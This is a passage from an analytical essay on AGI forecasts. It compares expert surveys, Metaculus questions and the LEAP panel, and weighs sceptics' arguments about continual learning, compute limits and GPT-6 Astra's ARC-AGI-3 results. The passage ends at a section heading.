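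The respondents' own examples count against another possible explanation, that people imagine physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The jobs they named as likely to be among the last automated were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare had 56 answers and management 49. Many respondents apparently thought their own kind of work would be automated last, though programming has since become one of the things AI does best.

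Finally, some people may have predicted adoption instead of feasibility. This would easily add decades and make the HLMI date the better guide to what AI will be able to do.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations directly. The team could do so fairly easily by attaching the assumption about science to both questions, or by giving half the respondents the full-automation question without the list of jobs. The team has tested only one effect of wording on these dates by experiment, the difference between asking with fixed years and asking with fixed probabilities, which was 17 years in 2023.

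Many respondents may also have had no particular date in mind. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 round, the median answers for full automation were a 10% chance in 50 years, 50% in 100 years and 90% in 200 years. Such round figures look more like a way of saying "a very long time" than the result of a calculation. Grace writes in the FAQ that there is little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates.

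### The chance of an early arrival

For both events, the 10% dates are much earlier than the 50% dates. In 2023 the 10% date for full automation was 2037, only ten years after the one for HLMI, although the 50% dates were 69 years apart. People who gave full automation a very late 50% date had not ruled out its coming early.

Grace and colleagues also found that the 50% dates had moved earlier since 2016, while the 10% dates had moved later. The researchers surveyed had become more confident that human-level AI would come by the middle of the century, but no more inclined to expect it almost immediately.

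The survey reports do not highlight a probability for 2031, but the published dates allow a rough estimate if we assume that HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year. An annual chance of just under 3% from late 2023 closely matches the researchers' answers, giving a 10% chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. It implies about a 20% chance by the end of 2031. The same method applied to the latest round's 2042 date gives an annual chance of 3.8% and about a 24% chance by the end of 2031.

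Some of that probability was for 2025 and 2026, which have passed without a machine that meets the definition. For the five years from 2027 to 2031, an annual chance of 3.8% comes to about 17%, or one in six. The typical researcher in the survey therefore thinks it unlikely that machines will be able to do everything better and more cheaply than people within those five years. But a one-in-six chance is still large enough that the forecast does not imply little will happen before 2042.

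### Narrow milestones and HLMI

AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks. In 2023 it listed 39 and asked each respondent to estimate when four of them would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it if it chose to.

The researchers thought there was at least an even chance that AI would be able to do most of the tasks within ten years. They expected that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners could not distinguish from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. The table shows some of the tasks they thought would take longest.

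| Task | Even chance, years from 2023 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 |
| HLMI (every task) | 24 | 2047 |

Some milestones have arrived early. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it at the end of 2022. AI also seems able to fine-tune a language model without help before the forecast date of 2028, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 did all the engineering for two machine-learning papers on their own. The most difficult item on the 2023 list, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, was forecast for about 2050. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis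 would be some 24 years early if it survives checking, although a person worked on it too.

These are selected successes, and other milestones on the list remain out of reach. The same agents failed badly at writing a good paper, and robots will not be able to wire a house soon. Still, one might expect a researcher who sees several milestones reached early to move their forecast for HLMI earlier by a similar amount.

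Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for the 32 tasks included in both moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Respondents evidently do not base their dates for AI doing everything on their dates for particular tasks. ChatGPT seems to have changed their general impression of the field much more than their view of any one task, and that impression can change quickly again.

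### Missing people and old answers

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. These response rates are ordinary for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

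A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The team has some evidence on this from 2023. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who took part expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. A balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

The shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies probably matters more. AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers published at the six venues, where these companies now publish less. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at these companies are probably underrepresented. Field and colleagues found a divide between academics and company researchers, so a survey with more company staff would probably give earlier dates.

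The answers are also old, because respondents gave them in December 2024, 21 months before publication. Since then, the longest time horizon that METR has measured has grown from 39 minutes to about a working week. Researchers brought their HLMI forecasts forward by 13 years after the release of ChatGPT, and they have probably changed them again in the last two years, but it is not known by how much.

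A newer poll doesn't help much. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so roughly two-thirds thought it was here or would arrive within five years. A sample that small would have a margin of error of about nine points even if Cybernews had picked it at random from the whole field. The poll's definition of AGI was also easier to meet than HLMI, because a system only had to match a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. And 52% of respondents said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of that two-thirds must have expected one within five years or given inconsistent answers.

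### Metaculus and its two kinds of general AI

Metaculus avoids the vagueness of "every task" by listing tests that a single AI system must pass. It has two long-running questions of this kind, one about "weakly general AI" and a harder one about the "first general AI system".

| Ability | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
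| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Average 90% across the MMLU exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

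The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. Winograd schemas are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the SAT is an American college-entrance exam. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and APPS is a collection of programming problems. Both questions require a unified system. For example, the program that plays the game or builds the car must also be able to describe its progress.

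These tests leave less room for interpretation than HLMI does. One system must pass all four, so the date depends on whichever test takes AI longest to pass. Language models reached the required scores on Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics some time ago. Once forecasters are sure that AI can pass a test, further progress on it cannot bring the date closer.

The remaining conditions of the weaker question depend largely on whether anyone tries to meet them. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019. AI companies train their models on text from much of the web, which contains far more than ten SAT exams, so a company would have to build a model specially to meet the question's limit on SAT exams. Exploring a video game from 1984 within 100 hours of play has little commercial value. A system that could meet every condition might therefore exist for years before anyone demonstrated it.

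The forecast date for weakly general AI can move later even while AI beats one benchmark after another. Suppose a forecaster believes that the technology is ready, but that there is only a 30% chance each year that somebody will run all the tests. Her median is about two years away. If a year passes and nobody has run them, her median is still about two years away, so her date has moved a year later even though she is no more pessimistic about AI.

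The harder question depends less on neglected contests, but it requires a robot with skilful hands. Its date has also moved later. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters at the end of 2024 gave a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. By February 2026, those dates had moved to 2029 and 2033, although METR's time horizons grew quickly over the same period.

Metaculus forecasters do not have to explain their forecasts, so the reason is uncertain. The gains in software did little to help AI assemble a model car, and forecasters may also have decided they had been too excited at the end of 2024.

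### Is AGI always 20 years away?

Sceptics often say that AGI is always about 20 years off. The best-known evidence is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions were much like old ones that had already failed.

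An obvious explanation is that 20 years is close enough to make a subject feel important, but far enough away that the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can hold her to it. A more respectable explanation, which also applies to the Metaculus question, is that she sees the same chance of a breakthrough every year. If she thinks AGI needs a breakthrough that has a 3.4% chance of coming in any given year, her median will always be 20 years ahead. Her forecast is reasonable, but the 20-year figure doesn't show whether the field is getting closer.

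In the AI Impacts survey, the forecast distance to AGI has fallen from 45 years to 37, then 24, then 18, although the latest forecast, 2042, appears to fit the old pattern. If researchers had kept AGI 45 years away, their date in 2024 would have been 2069. An earlier poll doesn't fit the pattern well either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median of around 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, which was 26 to 36 years away when the results were first published in 2014.

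In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a conditional date of 2050, which was 24 years ahead and just inside Armstrong and Sotala's range. The heads of the AI laboratories give dates two to ten years ahead, well outside that range.

The Metaculus forecast comes closest to staying a constant number of years away, though the number is much smaller. Its median date for the first general AI system was between six and seven years away at the end of 2024, and about seven years away in February 2026. With only two readings, 14 months apart, the similarity could easily be a coincidence. If the median is still seven years away in 2030, the sceptics' old complaint that AGI always stays the same distance away will apply to Metaculus too.

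## Researchers who expect AGI to take a decade or more

A survey can show that researchers expect AGI in the 2040s, but individual researchers have explained more fully why they expect a long wait. Some think today's models lack abilities that AGI would need, and others think AI companies will run short of money, electricity or chips before they build it. Few of them name a year, and the best-known one who did has since joined an AI company and become much more impressed by AI agents.

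### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before he founded AMI Labs, makes the most sweeping objection. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and LeCun thinks no amount of this training will give them an understanding of the world. He wants to build *world models*, which predict the results of an action so that a machine can compare plans before it acts. A robot with a good world model would predict that if it pushes a cup off a table, the cup will fall. LeCun would train these systems on video, sound and scientific data, which he thinks the makers of language models neglect.

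In April 2026, he called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). Asked whether they will, he answered "Absolutely no", according to *AI for the Real World* by Gamble, whose investment firm has a stake in AMI Labs. His reply to Musk in November suggests that he hasn't softened his view. He also has money at stake, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative to language models.

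The usual reply is that a model can't predict text well without representing whatever the text describes. Predicting the next move in a chess commentary, for example, is easier for a model that keeps track of the board. This argument is more convincing for subjects people write about at length than for things they rarely describe, such as how a wet rope moves.

LeCun's objection also concerns the method more than the date. It supports a long forecast only if world models take a long time to develop. If they worked well within two years, AGI could still arrive early.

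In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's Autopilot programme, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He held agents to a demanding standard, quoted in Willison (2025), that they should be like an employee or intern you would hire. The agents of the time fell well short, and The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* quotes him as saying "They just don't work." He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said that, averaging over his experience, "it just feels like a decade to me".

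At the time, thezvi agreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that it was premature to call 2025 the year of agents, except perhaps in coding. Karpathy changed his mind about coding first. By late December he was writing that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to work on using Claude to speed up its own development. In October, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he said that advanced AI could do in weeks what had taken very experienced professionals years, but that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. His forecast that AGI is a decade away may still prove right, but it is no longer safe to cite it as his current view.

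Hassabis lists similar gaps but still expects AGI within three years. In an April interview summarised by Tom's Guide, he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as problems that researchers had yet to solve. He disagrees with the sceptics mainly about how long these problems will take to solve.

Suppose AGI requires solving four problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved within three years. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all four in that time is about 6%. To give AGI even odds, he would have to be about 84% confident of solving each one. But if the four have a common cause, one advance might solve them together, and the overall chance could be close to that of a single problem. Memory and continual learning plausibly share a cause.

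### Learning after training

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, its *weights*, until its predictions improve. The company then freezes the weights and releases the model. Information from a user affects the model's answers only while it is in the *context*, the text the model can read at one time. Unlike an employee, who will usually do better after being corrected, a model with frozen weights will repeat a mistake unless someone supplies the correction again.

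Continual learning would let the weights keep changing as the model works. The main technical difficulty is that the same weights store many skills, so a lesson in one can damage another. Let *L*_old be the model's error on what it already knows and *L*_new its error on a new lesson. One small training step of size η on the new lesson changes the old error by approximately

Δ*L*_old ≈ −η (∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new)

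Each ∇ term is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest. The old error falls if the two gradients point in similar directions, because their product is positive, and rises if they point in opposing directions. After many steps that raise the old error, the model may lose a skill completely, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

Ordinary training limits the damage by mixing examples of every kind. A model that learned on the job would get its experience in whatever order it came, and might see only insurance claims for three months. It would have to learn from one or two corrections instead of thousands of examples, select what to keep, and reject false or malicious lessons. It would also be awkward to sell, because a company now serves one tested set of weights to all its customers, whereas models that learned separately would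 each need their own storage and safety checks.

Developers have several workarounds.

| Workaround | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The model rereads earlier work each time | The space runs out, and the model may overlook details |
| Notes and search | The model saves notes and looks them up later | It has to know what to write down and when to look |
| Compaction | Software replaces a long history with a shorter version | Anything the shorter version omits is lost |
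| Periodic retraining | The company trains a new version on recent data | Lessons arrive late and are rarely specific to one user |

Notes may be enough for facts, such as which client wants invoices in euros. They are less promising for skills, because few people could turn a good editor's judgement into written instructions. Someone who expects AGI soon can reply that the models already have many skills and mainly need facts about a particular workplace. Whether notes are enough probably depends more on how much of a job people learn by practice and can't write down, which varies a lot between jobs, than on any property of the models.

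### Ten abilities and one score

Today's models are also very uneven. Karpathy, quoted in R&D World, noted that they can solve complex mathematics problems while struggling with "some very dumb problems". Brockman accepts that the first AGI will be "jagged" in this way, but expects even its weakest abilities to be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and his co-authors, tries to measure the unevenness. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from people's results on many kinds of mental tests. Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted the tests for machines and left out six physical and sensory abilities, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive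 coevolution* (2026) explains. Each of the remaining ten abilities contributes up to ten points to an AI's score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
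| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 95% around September 2028, which is close to Khoja's forecast of an even chance by the end of that year. But three of the ten abilities, including both kinds of long-term memory, did not improve.

A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90, so Khoja's forecast cannot come true unless AI earns at least half the points for storage. His date is therefore partly a forecast of when AI will be capable of continual learning, or have workarounds good enough to pass the tests for it.

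The choice of a simple average is debatable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero. Zero seems too low for a system as useful as GPT-5, but a score of 90% would also be misleading for a system with total amnesia, because a person with that profile could not hold most jobs.

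The GPT-5 scores are more than a year old, though *A minimal dynamical model* still used them in November 2026. Newer models may well do better, and it would be especially useful to know whether any has scored above zero for storage.

### Money, electricity and chips

The computing power behind the leading models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and early 2025, or about 4.6 times a year. Sceptics doubt that this can last. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When Astra came out, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said that another 400,000 should come online, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. Even if OpenAI used all 400,000 to train a single model, that would be a fourfold increase, which is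 less than one year's growth at the old rate.

Five more years at that rate would multiply the computing power by about 2,000. A training run of the same length would need 200 million of today's chips, or 20 million if chips became ten times faster. At an assumed $30,000 each, those 20 million would cost $600 billion. If each used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, together they would draw 30 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of Great Britain. A company could reduce the number of chips needed by training for longer, and governments might help to pay. But the growth could hardly continue for another five years after that.

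Each gain also takes more computing power than the one before. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the computing power used in training. Under that rule, cutting the error by 10% takes about eight times as much computing power, and halving it takes a million times as much. The 2,000-fold increase would reduce the error by only about a third.

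The rule says nothing directly about usefulness, however. Small reductions in prediction error have accompanied large improvements in what models can do.

Gary Marcus stresses that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and he told an audience in October 2025 that the trend had already begun to fade. Sarma and colleagues also treat scaling laws as empirical regularities, but they count them among the inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value, along with hardware economics and the large sums that well-informed investors are risking. They disagree with Marcus about how far ahead to extrapolate the laws.

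Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Reinforcement learning is one reason he could be right. When it uses 1% of the computing power in a training run, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Companies could expand this kind of training with little extra computing power while its share was small, but they can't repeat that now that its share has grown.

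The measurements don't yet show a slowdown. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Astra kept up that pace. METR's time horizons were still doubling in under four months in November. This is good evidence against Marcus's claim that progress had already faded, but much weaker evidence against Ord, whose forecast is about the coming years.

AI that does research could in principle make up for a shortage of chips by finding better algorithms. But in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) expects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as help from AI does, whereas METR attributed most of it to AI. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, he argues, and a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more chips.

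Tadepalli also uses a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply people work about 1.3 times as fast with the newest AI, far below the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's informal staff polls. In the model he uses, a 1.3-fold gain speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%, though he thinks the true effect is somewhat larger. The survey doesn't count any help that GPT-5.2 already gave.

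Tadepalli argues against superintelligence in 2027, and does not claim that AGI is a decade away. But if experiments need as many chips as he says, automating research would not free AI companies from the limits on money and electricity.

### Is GPT-6 Astra already AGI?

Some people in the industry believe AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman ended his briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but is leaving users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

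Much of the dispute was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. People can solve every game. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports tests of Astra with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a task. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings, and at every setting the adapter run cost less, about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

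| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. The model was the same in both cases, so better memory was enough to remove nearly all its failures. This gives some support to the view that workarounds can replace continual learning, at least within a single game. It does not test whether Astra could improve at a job over several months.

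Many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. The article adds that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by NVIDIA, so a near-perfect score is not unique to Astra.

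Critics disagree about whether the adapter was fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both may be right, since OpenAI's customers can use the features with Astra but a rival cannot apply them to its own model. The Standard score is better for comparing models. The adapter score is more informative about what a customer could get Astra to do, because the adapter lets Astra keep its reasoning between steps, as people do at work.

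ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that the games measure only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to something new, and doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist.

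The evidence for Astra is weaker by the standard in OpenAI's own charter, which concerns economically valuable work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that requires automating a whole workflow. The Next Web reports that the firm Artificial Analysis found Astra did worse than its predecessor on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance. A system that outperformed people at most work would be unlikely to get these results, although benchmark percentages do not measure shares of the economy.

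Before Astra existed, Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which companies can often game, with flexibility in the real world. He was more generous about Astra itself, and gleem quotes him in *On Progress Toward AGI* as saying that several reports suggested "a genuine advance", and that he felt vindicated because Astra builds symbolic world models, which he had recommended for almost a decade.

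ARC Prize's recordings support him on this point. As Astra played, it invented a compact notation for the objects in each game, the rules they followed and its planned moves. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", lists changes to two numbered mechanisms. This is harder for LeCun to explain, because he wants a world model to do the same thing, which is to predict the effects of actions and plan with those predictions. He could answer that a game with exact rules is much easier to model than a real kitchen.

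### Sceptical predictions that failed

ARC Prize made one of the clearest mistakes before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when it expected AI to need far more actions than people, even on games the AI could solve, because the AI would have to explore more. It used about 500 members of the public for comparison. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

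Two essays on the Effective Altruism Forum relied on similar gaps. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* used ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, to illustrate how far models were from ordinary human thinking. Its author called the test a low bar that AI might clear within a few years, so a high score would not refute the essay. But even with the Standard harness, the best score on the next version rose from under 1% to 62.7% within months. Gaps that close so quickly are poor evidence that AGI is far off.

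*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* goes further, claiming that language models have made no progress on six fundamental problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The claim no longer holds for generalisation, since Astra worked out games it had never seen. The evidence on data efficiency is mixed, because Astra needed little experience of each game but had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The claim holds up best for continual learning, where companies have improved the workarounds but still sell models with frozen weights.

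## The same experts on benchmarks and on AGI

Most people who have misjudged a benchmark have never published an AGI date, so their mistakes can't show whether people who underestimate progress on benchmarks also predict AGI too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 date, offers better evidence because its members have forecast both.

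### Who sits on the panel

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and surveys LEAP's members about once a month, asking five or six questions each time. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Two other groups answer the same questions for comparison.

| Group | People | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
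| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or NVIDIA |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy experts | 119 | Many work at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND |
| Superforecasters | 60 | They have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics |
| General public | 1,400 | Most had taken an active part in the institute's earlier studies |

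An expert who answers every survey earns $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, and the median superforecaster spent an hour and a half. The payment and prizes are better incentives than those in most surveys of researchers, which pay people the same whatever they answer. But they work best for questions that resolve soon, and no one can win a prize for correctly forecasting the date of AGI until it arrives, if it does.

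Most of the people the institute wanted did not join. Of the 1,640 industry candidates on its list, 57 completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. The institute weights the answers to correct for this, and Murphy and colleagues found that the weighting barely changed the results. The correction works only if the laboratory staff who joined think like those who did not.

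The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts in LEAP's first three surveys, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This is surprising, because economists have a reputation for doubting AI and industry staff for believing in it, and Field and colleagues found a divide between academics and company researchers. If LEAP is right, a panel with more laboratory staff might not give a much earlier AGI date. However, the comparison was made before LEAP asked about AGI.

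### The AGI question

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than 50% of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, and in what year they expected this to happen if it did. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it was on sale, beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and had running costs of at most five times the cost of a person doing the same work.

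For example, if a lawyer charges $400 to review a contract, the system may cost up to $2,000 to run on the same job. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so professionals who get better by using AI do not make the test harder. A footnote to the institute's summary instead describes the milestone as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That would be harder to meet in most occupations, and a panelist who had it in mind would probably have given a later date.

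The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives rough overall chances.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
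| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 80% | 32% |
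| Median | 80% | 50% | 32% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' individual overall probabilities is 32%. If A and C swapped their answers in the middle column, both methods would give 40%. Real panelists' answers probably look more like the swapped version, since someone who doubts that AGI will ever arrive is likely to expect a long wait if it does, so the rough figures may not be far off.

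The institute's summary gives no figure for 2031. Spreading the 20% evenly over the years to 2039 gives about 8% for the five years from 2027 to 2031, roughly half of what the same method gives for the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey. The panelists' actual figure could easily be lower, because they may think the next few years less likely than the late 2030s.

### The "rapid progress" answers

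LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, included a question that seemed to address the next few years more directly. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform anything. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

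The institute at first wrongly reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. The blog post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, follows up an objection by Yarrow Bouchard and separates three questions that had been mixed up.

| Question | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress by 2030? | Implied by the main text of the report |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | Implied by a footnote |
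| What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself |

The answers can differ a good deal. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people disagree about what they have seen. The share she should expect is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

The institute scores this question by squared error, which makes 32% her best answer, although her own probability is 20%. Few panelists probably did this calculation. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster has admitted misreading it. The 23% is probably a mixture of vote shares and plain probabilities.

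Answers to the later AGI question support the critics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI in the rapid scenario can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. That is a higher bar than the panel's definition of AGI, which excludes physical work. The median expert's answers in 2026 imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so a 23% chance of something harder by 2030 makes little sense. Part of the difference may be because the 23% is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, and because panelists only had to choose the nearest of three scenarios.

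The institute corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the design in his exchange with titotal. He argued that a question about the panel's future vote can be scored in 2030, even if no one ever settles whether progress was "really" rapid. He also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this answer. Both points are fair, but the number was the closest thing in the first surveys to a forecast of AGI by 2030, and newspapers and bloggers were likely to quote it on its own. titotal suggested also asking for each panelist's own probability, which would have added one line to the survey.

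*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects instead that even the slow scenario is very ambitious. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. A panelist who expected almost no progress still had to choose "slow", and the set of scenarios may have made fast progress seem more normal to her than it otherwise would have. If so, the bias would make the panel's forecasts too fast rather than too slow.

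The AGI question avoids the confusion between a probability and a share of votes, since panelists gave the chance that a majority would agree. But an expert who answers 2050 might expect AGI in 2045 and a panel that is slow to recognise it, or AGI in 2050 and a panel that recognises it at once.

### Three benchmarks

Panelists also forecast measures that don't depend on anybody's vote. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with what has happened so far.

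| Measure | Forecast made | Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Summer 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

#### FrontierMath

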